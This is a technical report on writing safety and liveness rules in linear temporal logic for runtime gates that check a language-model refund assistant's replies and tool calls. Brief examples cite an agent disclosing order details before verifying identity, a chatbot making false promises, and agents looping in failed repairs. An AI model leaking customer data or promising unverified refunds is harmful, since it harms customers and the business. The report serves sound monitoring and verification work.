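# Safety and liveness properties in linear temporal logic for gating language-model outputs at runtime

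## What does a runtime gate do, and what does temporal logic add to it?

A runtime gate is a program that receives each output of a language model, such as a reply to a customer or a command to another program, and delivers, blocks, replaces or delays it, or halts the run. The simplest gates check each output by itself, for instance by searching it for forbidden content. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as that something always holds, will eventually hold, or holds until something else does. Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to state how programs should behave over time. With LTL, a gate's rules can refer to what came earlier in a run and to what must still follow.

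The running example in this report is a shop's chat assistant, built on a language model, that answers refund requests. Each reply starts as a candidate, which the gate checks against the shop's policy. If the candidate passes, it goes to the customer. If it fails, the gate can send it for repair, which means the model produces a replacement and the gate checks that too. After a serious failure, the gate halts and nothing more goes out. The gate can also escalate, which means handing the case to a member of staff.

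### Why one reply at a time is not enough

Suppose the shop has two rules. The assistant must not promise a refund before the order system has verified the order, and nothing may reach the customer after the gate has halted. The reply "Your refund is on its way" is allowed only if the order has already been verified, so its wording alone doesn't determine whether it breaks the first rule. The second rule blocks every reply after a halt, even a polite and accurate one that would pass any inspection of its content.

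Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, put a number on what a check of single outputs loses. Let A be the action awaiting approval, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the action complies with policy given both. A guard that sees only A gives it a score g(A) between 0 and 1. Under squared error, the best such guard has an expected error of

E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

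A guard that sees the whole history still has the error in the left-hand term. The right-hand term is the error added by ignoring history, and it is zero only if an action has the same probability of compliance whatever came before it. If the refund promise is compliant after half of the histories that lead to it and forbidden after the other half, the variance is 1/4. The best score a guard can then give without the history is 0.5, and more computation on the same input cannot reduce the error.

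Such rules are common in at least one realistic policy. Kang and colleagues split the written policy of a simulated airline help desk into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the dialogue or on an earlier database lookup, or 26 if every borderline case is counted the other way. They also removed the conversation from the input of a language-model checker, leaving only the policy and the record of commands and results. On tasks that called for a change to a booking, the share of successful runs fell from 26% to zero, because the checker could no longer tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. This result supports giving a gate the history, but it isn't evidence for temporal logic in particular, since the checker didn't use any.

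Some serious rules can also be checked without a history of earlier actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two policies from a retail benchmark. One requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, which a gate can check from the proposed refund and the order record. The other requires the assistant to confirm the customer's identity before it does anything else. In one test, an assistant under a different guardrail opened an order and disclosed the details. Reading an order is harmless in itself, but the assistant had not first identified the customer.

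A programmer could enforce both of the shop's rules without LTL, using one variable to record that the order is verified, another to record that the gate has halted, and two conditional statements that check them. That is a sensible design for two rules. LTL becomes worthwhile when there are many rules and someone other than the programmer has to trust them. A formula has the same mathematical meaning regardless of who implements it, and standard algorithms turn it into the variables and checks a programmer would otherwise write by hand. A designer can also check, before writing any code, whether the formula contradicts another rule and whether any gate could enforce it.

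### Traces, propositions and labellers

LTL operates on a trace rather than on raw text. A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, where each step is a set of propositions. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one step and the smallest unit of a formula. Seven propositions recur in the refund example: *deliver* (a reply goes out), *valid* (the candidate passes the check), *violation* (the candidate fails the check), *repair* (a repair starts), *repaired* (a replacement has passed), *halted* (the gate is halted) and *escalated* (the case has gone to a person). The rule about promises uses two more: *verified*, true when the order system confirms the order, and *promise*, true when the reply that goes out promises a refund. Here is one short run.

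| Step | What happens | Propositions true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant asks for the order number; the reply passes and goes out | *valid*, *deliver* |
| 1 | The assistant proposes to promise a refund; the gate holds the reply and starts a repair | *violation*, *repair* |
| 2 | The replacement, which offers to look up the order, passes and goes out | *valid*, *repaired*, *deliver* |
| 3 | The order system confirms the order | *verified* |
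| 4 | The assistant promises the refund; the reply passes and goes out | *valid*, *promise*, *deliver* |
| 5 | The assistant proposes a reply containing another customer's address; the gate blocks it | *violation* |
| 6 | The gate halts | *halted* |

At step 1, *promise* is false because the gate never released the promise. Before releasing a reply, the gate has to label it as though it had been sent and add that provisional step to the trace. It sends the reply only if the trace still satisfies the rule. Agent-C, a system that Kamath and colleagues built, does the same with commands, testing whether the trace would still comply if the proposed command were appended.

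The labeller decides which propositions hold at each step. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define it as a function from the whole history of inputs and outputs to a set of propositions, so its labels may depend on more than the latest reply. It can be a parser, a classifier, a unit test, a human reviewer or another language model. A few lines of code can determine *verified* from the order system's response, but determining *promise* takes some judgement about language. A wrong label there leads to a wrong verdict, even if the logic is sound.

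The trace must also contain the history that the rule refers to, because without it a temporal rule does no more than a check on a single output. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" to recorded benchmark runs. The widely used AgentDojo recordings contain no approval events, so the rule fired on every risky action, and a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts.

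### The syntax and semantics of LTL

An LTL formula is built from propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, X for "at the next step" and U for "until". "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) follow from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. Write σ for an infinite trace, σᵢ for the set of propositions at step i, and σ, i ⊨ φ for "formula φ is true of σ at step i". Then:

- σ, i ⊨ p exactly when the proposition p is in σᵢ;
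- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ is not true at i;
- σ, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when φ and ψ are both true at i;
- σ, i ⊨ X φ exactly when σ, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when there is a step j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. In the run above, X *repaired* is false at step 0 but true at step 1, because *repaired* is true at step 2. The formula ¬*promise* U *verified* is true at step 0 because *verified* is true at step 3 and *promise* is false at steps 0, 1 and 2.

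The other operators are abbreviations. F φ, "eventually φ", stands for true U φ. At step 0, F *halted* is true and F *escalated* is false, since nobody hands the case to a person. G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at the present step and every later one. G(*deliver* → *valid*) is true of the run because the deliveries, at steps 0, 2 and 4, are all valid. LTL formulas of this kind depend only on the step at which they are evaluated and the steps after it, so G ¬*violation* is false at step 0 but true at step 6, after both violations have occurred.

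φ W ψ ("weak until") stands for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Unlike U, it doesn't require ψ ever to hold. At step 5 of the run, ¬*deliver* W *escalated* is true because nothing is delivered from then on, but ¬*deliver* U *escalated* is false because the escalation never happens.

The shop's rules now take one line each:

¬*promise* W *verified*

G(*halted* → G ¬*deliver*)

The promise rule needs the weak operator W because a customer may close the chat before giving an order number. The system then verifies nothing and the assistant promises nothing. That should not count as a breach, but the formula would be false with U in place of W. A rule with W fails only when a forbidden event happens, while a rule with U can also fail because the event it requires never happens. This difference is close to the distinction between safety and liveness.

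### When a run stops

The definitions above assume an infinite trace, but a chat about a refund ends. The rest of this report assumes that when a run stops, its last step repeats forever. The run in the table therefore continues with *halted* at steps 7, 8, 9 and so on, and every formula has a definite value. If the run had stopped at step 1, *violation* and *repair* would repeat forever and F *repaired* would be false, which is sensible for an unfinished repair. *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications* uses the same device, allowing an infinite sequence that has reached a final state to repeat it without counting as redundant.

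If the record had ended at step 4, this convention would make it describe a gate that delivers the same refund promise forever. A gate should therefore end its record with an empty step or one that describes a lasting condition, such as *halted*.

Repeating a step elsewhere in the trace does not affect most formulas. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* states that it can change a formula's value only if the formula contains X. If the log recorded step 1 twice, for example, X *repaired* would be false at the first copy. A designer who uses X therefore has to define what counts as a step, and text has no natural division into steps. Alamdari and colleagues allow each sentence of a reply to be its own step.

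Some authors prefer a variant called LTLf, which interprets formulas on finite traces directly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for its survey because it treats a plan as a finite list of actions. LTLf suits a run that is over. For a run still under way, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) argues for keeping infinite traces, because the behaviour continues and only the observation is finite. This applies to a gate in mid-conversation, so the gate should not apply the repetition convention before the run ends, because step 1 is only briefly the latest step and the repair may well succeed.

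### One run or every run

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced the idea of using temporal logic on programs. Earlier work on correctness had mostly treated a program as a function that takes an input, computes and stops. Pnueli had in mind operating systems, which normally run without halting. He modelled an execution as a sequence of states and singled out two kinds of property: invariances, which hold throughout the execution, as in G p, and eventualities, which link one situation to a later one, as in G(*request* → F *grant*).

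Pnueli wanted to prove such properties of every possible execution. To prove an invariance, one shows that it holds at the start and that every transition of the program preserves it. This requires a precise enough description of the transitions to reason about, which nobody has for a language model. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers formal verification of such models before deployment impractical for this reason and recommends runtime verification, which checks the observed behaviour of each execution as it runs. A passing verdict covers only the execution that was checked, and no number of passing executions proves that the next one will pass.

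A gate is an ordinary program, usually a small one, so one can try to prove, using Pnueli's approach, that its released output satisfies a formula whatever the model proposes. Such a proof covers every run of the gate and assumes nothing about the model, but it does not check whether the labels are correct.

### Text and tool calls

A gate may check text meant for a person to read or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program with a function name and arguments, such as an instruction to cancel order 4471. Much of the research concerns agents, which are language models that act through tools, and most of the gates in that research check tool calls. Agent-C's trace, for example, is a list of calls, their outputs and the state of the tools.

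Tool calls are much easier to label, because a parser can read them. Kekatos and colleagues also record user and assistant messages in the trace, but their monitor works on the trace's structure, so it can check only three of the four classes of policy they define. It can check policies about the current call, about data from earlier in the trace, and about how long ago something happened, but not policies about the meaning of free text.

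The shop's promise rule belongs partly to that class. In *PolicyGuard*, the checker reads the whole conversation, but it runs only when the agent is about to make a call that changes something. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses a refund promised in words with no call behind it. Such a promise can still bind a company, and Alamdari and colleagues cite the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements. A guarantee for tool calls therefore extends to replies only if a labeller can detect the promises in them.

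## What separates a safety guarantee from a liveness guarantee?

The shop's promise rule is a safety property, because it forbids something from happening. A rule that a refund case must eventually reach a member of staff is a liveness property, because it requires something to happen. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't mean the output is harmless, so a rule that no reply may contain a semicolon is also a safety property.

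*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the two terms for programs in which several processes run at once. In one of its examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the program never adds a message to a full buffer or takes one from an empty buffer. Lamport's example of a liveness property is that a program terminates if its input is correct. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) explains that he was generalising two properties that Robert Floyd had proved of ordinary programs in 1967, that a program never stops with a wrong result and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms are meant to stop, so Lamport needed broader categories.

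A safety guarantee says that something bad never happens, and a liveness guarantee says that something good eventually does. This familiar wording appears in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Owicki and Lamport, 1982). One of the paper's examples of liveness is that every request eventually gets an answer, which a shop would also want of its chat assistant.

This wording works for simple rules but not for all rules. For example, "Nothing goes out until a member of staff approves, and someone does approve" forbids one event and requires another, so classifying it takes an exact definition.

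### Bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that comply with it. An LTL formula defines such a set, the traces that satisfy it. A finite beginning of a trace is a bad prefix for a property if no continuation of it complies, a term that *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) uses in this sense. Write uτ for the finite sequence u followed by the infinite sequence τ. Then:

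- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning u such that uτ is outside P for every τ.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite sequence u there is some τ such that uτ is in P.

For the promise rule, ¬*promise* W *verified*, a bad prefix is any finite beginning of a run that contains a promise with no order confirmation at or before that step. If the gate had released the promise at step 1 of the run in the table above, steps 0 and 1 would have formed a bad prefix, and the confirmation at step 3 would have come too late. Every run that violates the rule begins with such a prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

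F *escalated* is a liveness property because, whatever has happened so far, a member of staff may still take the case at the next step. Kupferman and Vardi point out in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* that liveness properties have no bad prefixes and therefore no finite counterexamples. While the chat is going on, nobody can prove from its log that F *escalated* is false. Once the chat has stopped, its last step counts as repeating forever, so the formula is false if nobody took the case.

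A continuation may be any sequence of steps, including one the gate could never produce, so F *escalated* would still be a liveness property if the shop had no staff to escalate to. The classification depends only on the formula, not on whether a particular gate satisfies it.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the same definition of safety to agents that act through tools. One of his policies caps the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. A bad prefix ends with the transfer that takes the total over the cap, even if no single transfer looks suspicious. His rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still arrive.

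A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, but a liveness property may require something that no single step can fulfill. For example, the formula G F *deliver* requires that at every point in the run another reply is still to be delivered, so only an infinite series of deliveries satisfies it.

Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, because "something good" has no exact meaning. They argue instead that other definitions would be worse. A looser one would admit a property with a bad prefix, and reaching a bad prefix is what a safety property forbids. A stricter one would exclude clear cases of liveness. For example, they consider requiring that a complying trace still comply after any finite sequence of steps is added to its start. This would exclude G(*violation* → F *escalated*), which requires an escalation after every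 violation. A trace with no violations and no escalations complies, but it stops complying if a single violation is added to its start.

*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) uses a simpler definition, under which a property is a safety property if a trace satisfies it exactly when every finite beginning of the trace, extended by repeating its last step forever, also satisfies it. This definition agrees with the bad-prefix definition on properties that are unaffected by repeating a step, which are the only ones Lamport considers. The two definitions disagree on G(*deliver* → X ¬*deliver*), which forbids two deliveries in a row. The rule is a safety property by the bad-prefix definition, because every violation contains two successive deliveries, which form a bad prefix. It fails Lamport's test because a trace that alternates between delivering and waiting satisfies the rule,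 but repeating one of its deliveries breaks it. The bad-prefix definition is the one to use for rules that contain X.

### Closed sets and dense sets

Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with describing the two kinds of property using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness. Two traces are near if they agree for a long time before they first differ. A set of traces is closed if it contains every trace that its members come arbitrarily near to, and dense if its members come arbitrarily near to every trace. On the number line, the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints is closed, and the fractions are dense.

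Safety properties are exactly the closed sets of traces, where two traces are near each other if they share a long prefix. Suppose members of a safety property P come arbitrarily near to a trace. Every finite prefix of that trace is then also a prefix of some member of P, so the trace has no bad prefix and P must include it. F *escalated* is not closed. Traces whose only event is one escalation, at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on, all satisfy it, but they come arbitrarily near to the trace with no escalation, which violates it.

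Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets of traces. A set is dense when its members come arbitrarily close to every trace. This happens exactly when every finite sequence of steps can be extended to a member of the set, which is how liveness is defined.

Safety rules joined by "and" always form another safety rule, but liveness rules joined the same way may not form another liveness rule. For example, F G *halted* requires the gate to stay halted from some point on, and G F ¬*halted* requires it to be running again and again. Any finite beginning can be continued to satisfy either formula, but no trace satisfies both. A designer therefore has to check liveness rules together as well as one at a time.

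Alpern and Schneider prove something stronger, that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For any rule R, the formula

(R ∨ F G *halted*) ∧ (R ∨ F G ¬*halted*)

is equivalent to R, because a gate can't end up both permanently halted and permanently running. Each bracket alone is a liveness property, since any beginning can continue in either way. Even the promise rule can take this form, and its bad prefixes then appear only when the brackets are combined.

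### The decomposition theorem

The more useful theorem in *Defining Liveness* is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove it with closed and dense sets, but bad prefixes are enough for the proof. For any property P, let C be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P, and let L be the set of traces that belong to P or have a bad prefix for P.

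1. C is a safety property. A trace outside C contains a bad prefix for P. Every other continuation of that prefix contains it too and is also outside C, so the prefix is bad for C as well.
2. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence of steps. If some continuation belongs to P, that continuation is in L. If none does, the sequence is a bad prefix for P, and all its continuations are in L.
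3. C ∩ L = P. A trace in P contains no bad prefix for P, so it is in both sets. A trace in both sets contains no bad prefix, so it can be in L only by belonging to P.

Lamport shows that C is the strongest safety property that P implies. C therefore excludes every violation of P that a finite record could reveal, and L excludes the remaining violations.

Suppose the shop decides that nothing may go out until a member of staff approves. With *approved* as the proposition that someone has just approved, the rule ¬*deliver* U *approved* splits as follows:

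¬*deliver* U *approved* ≡ (¬*deliver* W *approved*) ∧ F *approved*

The left side directly implies both parts of the right side. Conversely, F *approved* guarantees a first approval, and the weak until rules out any delivery before it, which is what U requires.

A run that delivers at step 2 and gets its approval at step 4 satisfies F *approved* but violates the weak until. The reverse is true of a run in which the gate waits forever for approval. The full rule excludes both runs and is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

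The split is not unique. The construction in the proof gives the same safety part, but its liveness part is F(*approved* ∨ *deliver*), which is weaker than F *approved*. A run with a premature delivery satisfies this weaker formula even if nobody ever approves, but that run violates the safety part.

In *Recognizing safety and liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1987) report that Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had classified "until" as liveness two years earlier. Alpern and Schneider object that "until" can fail at an identifiable step, as it does here when a delivery comes before approval.

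The same paper gives a mechanical test that uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can keep returning to an accepting state forever. Standard procedures translate LTL formulas into these automata. The automaton for the approval rule has two states, *waiting* and *done*, and only *done* is accepting. It stays in *waiting* until the first approval, then moves to *done* and remains there. If a delivery comes first, the automaton has no transition and rejects the trace.

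The test first deletes any state from which the machine can no longer reach an accepting state (this machine has no such states), then makes every remaining state accepting. The altered machine can reject a trace only by running out of transitions, so it accepts exactly the safety part of the property. The original property is a safety property if the alteration adds no traces, and a liveness property if the altered machine accepts every trace. The approval rule is neither, because its altered machine accepts the trace that waits forever, which the original rejected, and still rejects early deliveries.

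A designer who knows the kind of property also knows what sort of proof to look for. Alpern and Schneider show that an invariance argument is enough for safety properties that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. For liveness, the proof also needs a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of repair attempts left.

### Co-safety

A property is co-safety if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning after which every continuation also satisfies it. Equivalently, its negation is a safety property. For example, F *escalated* is a co-safety property because once the case has reached a person, nothing later can undo that. Its negation, G ¬*escalated*, is a safety property. In topological terms, co-safety properties are the open sets, since safety properties are the closed sets.

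Co-safety and liveness overlap but are not the same, as these four formulas show.

| Formula | Safety | Liveness | Co-safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*promise* W *verified* | yes | no | no |
| F *escalated* | no | yes | yes |
| G F *deliver* | no | yes | no |
| ¬*deliver* U *approved* | no | no | yes |

The approval rule is co-safety because the first approval satisfies it, provided that nothing was delivered earlier. G F *deliver* is not co-safety, because deliveries may stop after any finite number of steps.

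### What a deadline changes

"The case eventually reaches a person" is a liveness property, but "the case reaches a person within three steps" is a safety property. Write F≤k φ for "φ holds now or within the next k steps". It needs no new operator, because it abbreviates a finite disjunction. For k = 3:

F≤3 *escalated* = *escalated* ∨ X *escalated* ∨ X X *escalated* ∨ X X X *escalated*

The formula F≤3 *escalated* requires an escalation within steps 0 to 3. If those steps contain none, they form a bad prefix, and a later escalation doesn't help. The formula is also a co-safety property, since the first four steps determine whether it holds. G(*violation* → F≤3 *escalated*) applies the same deadline to every violation in a run. It is a safety property whose bad prefixes contain a violation at some step i and no escalation from step i to step i + 3.

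Every trace that satisfies F *escalated* meets some deadline, but no single deadline holds for all such traces. Writing F *escalated* out in the same way would therefore take an infinite disjunction. Each F≤k *escalated* is a closed set, but an infinite union of closed sets need not be closed, and the union that gives F *escalated* is not.

A deadline makes the rule stricter, because an escalation one step late counts as a violation. The deadline is also measured in steps, not seconds, so three steps may pass within one reply if the log treats each sentence as a step. To limit elapsed time, a designer can add a proposition *timeout*, true when a timer runs out, and write ¬*timeout* W *escalated*. This formula is a safety property and does not use X. It holds trivially if the timer never runs out, but together with F *timeout* it implies F *escalated*. The remaining liveness assumption is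 that the timer eventually runs out, which is usually safer to assume than that a busy member of staff will respond.

Lamport argues that liveness is useful in practice, even though a guarantee without a deadline is useless in theory because nobody can wait forever. Proving that a program eventually finishes is easier than proving that it finishes within a given time, which is hard, and a program that never finishes can't meet any deadline. The proof also requires understanding what the program must do to finish, which helps in judging how long it will take.

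### Why a gate needs both

A gate that never delivers anything satisfies every rule against bad output. It makes no unverified promises and sends nothing after a halt. Ray's model removes blocked actions from the trace before judging it, so if the actions so far contain no bad prefix, blocking the next action cannot create one. In a trace that records every step, however, a deadline for replying is a safety property that a silent gate breaks. Ray also notes that a statistical method for certifying a low rate of missed violations may meet its target by blocking every action, a solution he calls vacuous.

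If a gate releases only candidates marked *valid*, a bug that keeps the labeller from ever marking one *valid* would silence the gate. Tests of the shop's promise and halting rules would all still pass. Lamport recommends checking liveness properties partly to catch such mistakes, since a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Here, a test run that stops without a delivery would fail F *deliver* and expose the bug.

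Liveness alone is no better. A gate bound only by F *halted* may release a thousand forbidden promises before it halts, or a million, because no finite amount of misconduct can break a liveness property. The shop could instead require both

¬*promise* W *verified*

G(*violation* → F(*deliver* ∨ *escalated*))

The second formula requires that after every rejected candidate, the customer eventually gets a reply or is transferred to a person. A gate that releases everything violates the first formula as soon as the assistant promises a refund on an unverified order. If a gate instead stays silent and never escalates, any candidate that fails the check leads to a violation of the second formula, but nobody can confirm this from the chat log until the run has ended.

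## How are output validity, halting and repair written as formulas?

Three formulas cover most of what the shop wants from its gate:

G(*deliver* → *valid*)

G(*violation* → X *halted*)

G(*repair* → F *repaired*)

The three formulas require that only valid replies go out, that a failed candidate leads to a halt, and that a repair that starts also finishes. Each formula pairs a trigger with a response, which is due at the same step for validity, at the next step for halting, and at any step from then on for repair. Validity and halting are safety properties because a missing response can be detected at a specific step. Repair completion is a liveness property because the response could still come at a later step.

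### Output validity

G(*deliver* → *valid*) is an invariant, meaning that it applies G to a condition that contains no temporal operators. Any beginning that contains a delivery without *valid* is a bad prefix. Whether a step meets the condition does not depend on earlier steps, so the gate needs no memory to apply the formula and can carry on after a crash that empties its log. The promise rule requires the log because it depends on whether the order system has already confirmed the order.

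The formula covers replacements as well as first attempts, since *valid* describes whichever candidate the gate is about to release. It places no condition on steps without a delivery, so a gate may withhold a perfectly good reply. To rule that out, the shop can add the converse:

G((*valid* ∧ ¬*halted*) → *deliver*)

This formula is also an invariant, although it resembles a liveness property because it requires an action. If the gate withholds a good reply outside a halt, it violates the formula at that step. Neither formula specifies what should happen after a candidate fails.

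The formulas G(*deliver* → *valid*) and G(*deliver* → ¬*violation*) differ when the labeller crashes or times out and returns no verdict. Both *valid* and *violation* are then false, so the first formula forbids delivery and the second permits it.

Rules for tool calls have the same weakness when they depend on facts the agent may never have looked up. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, checked recorded runs of a retail benchmark against five rules of this kind. Their rule on where refunds may go is

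G((*return_call* ∧ *known*) → (*original* ∨ *gift*))

where *known* means that earlier tool results supply the evidence, and *original* and *gift* stand for the two permitted destinations. If the agent never retrieved the order, *known* is false and the rule holds trivially. They therefore pair each rule with a second one of the form G(*call* → *known*), which separates compliant runs from runs that nobody can judge. The second rule matters in practice. Across 359 runs, their rule that a replacement item must be an available variant of the same product found 2 violations and left 12 runs undecided for lack of evidence.

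### Halting

G(*violation* → X *halted*) requires the gate to be halted at the step after every violation. A violation followed by a step without *halted* is a bad prefix, so checking the formula takes only one bit of memory to record whether the previous step contained a violation.

On its own, the formula stops nothing from going out. It needs a companion that gives *halted* its effect:

G(*halted* → ¬*deliver*)

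This is an invariant. The pair still doesn't cover the step where the violation occurs, because the halt begins one step later. At the violation step, the validity formula blocks the failed candidate, provided the labeller never marks a candidate both *valid* and *violation*.

Replacing X with F gives G(*violation* → F *halted*), a liveness property that sets no limit on how much output is released before the halt.

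The halting formula is stricter than the shop may intend. In the seven-step example run, the gate holds back a premature refund promise at step 1 and delivers a replacement at step 2. That breaks the formula, since the gate isn't halted at step 2. If the shop wants a halt only when the gate doesn't attempt a repair, it can write

G((*violation* ∧ ¬*repair*) → X *halted*)

which is still a safety property. The example run satisfies it: the gate starts a repair at step 1, and after the leaked address at step 5 it halts at step 6.

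None of these formulas determines how long a halt lasts. A gate that halts for one step and then resumes satisfies them all. For a permanent halt, the shop adds

G(*halted* → X *halted*)

This formula requires a gate that is halted at one step to be halted at the next, and so at every later step. Together with G(*halted* → ¬*deliver*), it implies the shop's earlier rule, G(*halted* → G ¬*deliver*). The earlier rule doesn't imply permanence, because it allows *halted* to become false again as long as the gate delivers nothing afterwards. A permanent halt is a safety property, and any step without *halted* after a halted one completes a bad prefix. Restarting the gate's software can clear *halted*, so the gate has to store the halt somewhere that survives a restart.

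A permanent halt makes sense after the assistant tries to disclose a customer's address. For a misquoted refund amount, the shop may prefer a halt that lasts until a replacement passes:

G(*violation* → X(*halted* W *repaired*))

This is also a safety property. A bad prefix contains a violation and a later step without *halted*, with no *repaired* at that step or between the two. The weak until permits a halt that never ends, since the replacement may never pass. It also permits no halt at all if the replacement passes at the next step, as at step 2 of the example run. Requiring at least one halted step means also keeping G(*violation* → X *halted*).

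With U in place of W, the formula also requires the repair to succeed:

G(*violation* → X(*halted* U *repaired*))

Like the approval rule, this version is neither a safety nor a liveness property. A violation followed by an empty step is a bad prefix, but a halt that lasts forever breaks the formula without any bad prefix. The formula splits the same way, into the W version and G(*violation* → X F *repaired*).

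### Repair

G(*repair* → F *repaired*) is a liveness property because any finite beginning, however many failed attempts it contains, can continue with a step where *repaired* is true and then with empty steps forever. It isn't a co-safety property, since a new repair may always start and fail. In the system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, a trigger without a response likewise leaves a rule of this shape open while the session lasts, and the rule fails if the session ends before a response.

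One *repaired* step satisfies the formula for every repair that started before it. That is harmless if the gate works on one reply at a time. If it repairs two replies at once, one success can hide the other's failure, so the designer needs separate propositions for each reply.

Agents can get stuck in repeated repairs. Huang and colleagues sampled 500 failed runs from four benchmarks and looked for repeated unsuccessful repair, defined as at least two corrective attempts after which the same problem persisted. They found it in 119 runs. The problem remained unresolved in 104 of these, was later fixed in 11, and had an unclear outcome in 4. AI agents labelled the runs, and the sample included no successful ones, so the figures show that the pattern occurs but not how often repairs fail overall.

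A deadline turns repair completion into a safety property, as it does for escalation:

G(*repair* → F≤k *repaired*)

Meeting this deadline depends on the model, which has to write a replacement that passes within the limit. Whether a gate can promise that is a separate question, but the shop can avoid relying on it by accepting escalation as an alternative:

G(*repair* → F≤k (*repaired* ∨ *escalated*))

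This is also a safety property, weaker than the deadline for repair alone. When the limit approaches, the gate can hand the case to a member of staff. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives a similar rule for a crisis, under which a human reviews every flagged item within 30 minutes. A monitor that finds a breach can produce the beginning of the trace as proof.

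Without the deadline, the version with escalation is G(*repair* → F(*repaired* ∨ *escalated*)), a liveness property. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent helps a customer whose phone can't send picture messages. It repeats several repairs, never changes the phone's network mode, and hands the case off unresolved. In another run of the same task, the agent changes the mode and the messages work. If the hand-off counts as *escalated*, the failed run satisfies the formula with escalation but violates G(*repair* → F *repaired*). The shop has to decide whether it wants a working answer or only a definite end to the automated attempts.

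A gate can check the deadline with a counter that starts at 1 when a repair begins, goes up by one at each further step, and stops when *repaired* or *escalated* becomes true. The gate sets a new proposition, *overdue*, if the counter reaches k + 1, so the deadline formula reduces to the invariant G ¬*overdue*. *ProbGuard* (2025), which describes a monitor that predicts unsafe behaviour by agents, uses this reduction for response deadlines in autonomous driving, requiring that the system never enter a violation state. The counter must not restart when the gate makes another attempt, because the gate could then retry forever at short intervals without ever setting *overdue*.

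The shop can also limit the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues have a formula that allows at most two warnings about malformed output in a run, and the same pattern works for repairs:

¬F(*repair* ∧ X F(*repair* ∧ X F *repair*))

The limit of two repairs is a safety property because a third repair completes a bad prefix. The limit applies to the whole run, so two early repairs leave none for later. It doesn't require any action after the last attempt, so a gate that then stops without escalating still satisfies it. A designer would therefore combine it with one of the formulas that require a repair or an escalation.

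### Three traces

The traces below show how the formulas differ. The clean trace has no failures. In the repaired trace, the first replacement passes. In the retry trace, every replacement fails, and each failure counts as a new violation.

| Step | Clean | Repaired | Endless retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *valid*, *deliver* | *valid*, *deliver* | *valid*, *deliver* |
| 1 | *valid*, *deliver* | *violation* | *violation* |
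| 2 | none | *halted*, *repair* | *halted*, *repair*, *violation* |
| 3 | none | *valid*, *repaired*, *deliver* | *halted*, *repair*, *violation* |
| 4 onwards | none | none | *halted*, *repair*, *violation* |

The next table uses a deadline of three steps. Where a trace breaks a formula, the table gives the step that completes the bad prefix, or "no step" if the trace has no bad prefix.

| Formula | Kind | What breaks it | Clean | Repaired | Endless retries |
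|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(*deliver* → *valid*) | safety | a delivery without *valid* | holds | holds | holds |
| G(*halted* → ¬*deliver*) | safety | a delivery during a halt | holds | holds | holds |
| G(*violation* → X *halted*) | safety | a violation, then a step without *halted* | holds | holds | holds |
| G(*violation* → F *halted*) | liveness | a violation with no halt from then on | holds | holds | holds |
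| G(*halted* → X *halted*) | safety | a halted step, then one without *halted* | holds | fails, step 3 | holds |
| G(*violation* → X(*halted* W *repaired*)) | safety | a halt that is missing or ends before *repaired* | holds | holds | holds |
| G(*violation* → X(*halted* U *repaired*)) | neither | the same, or a halt with no *repaired* ever | holds | holds | fails, no step |
| G(*repair* → F *repaired*) | liveness | a repair with no *repaired* from then on | holds | holds | fails, no step |
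| G(*repair* → F(*repaired* ∨ *escalated*)) | liveness | a repair with neither from then on | holds | holds | fails, no step |
| G(*repair* → F≤3 *repaired*) | safety | no *repaired* by three steps after a repair | holds | holds | fails, step 5 |
| G(*repair* → F≤3 (*repaired* ∨ *escalated*)) | safety | neither by three steps after a repair | holds | holds | fails, step 5 |
| ¬F(*repair* ∧ X F(*repair* ∧ X F *repair*)) | safety | a third repair | holds | holds | fails, step 4 |

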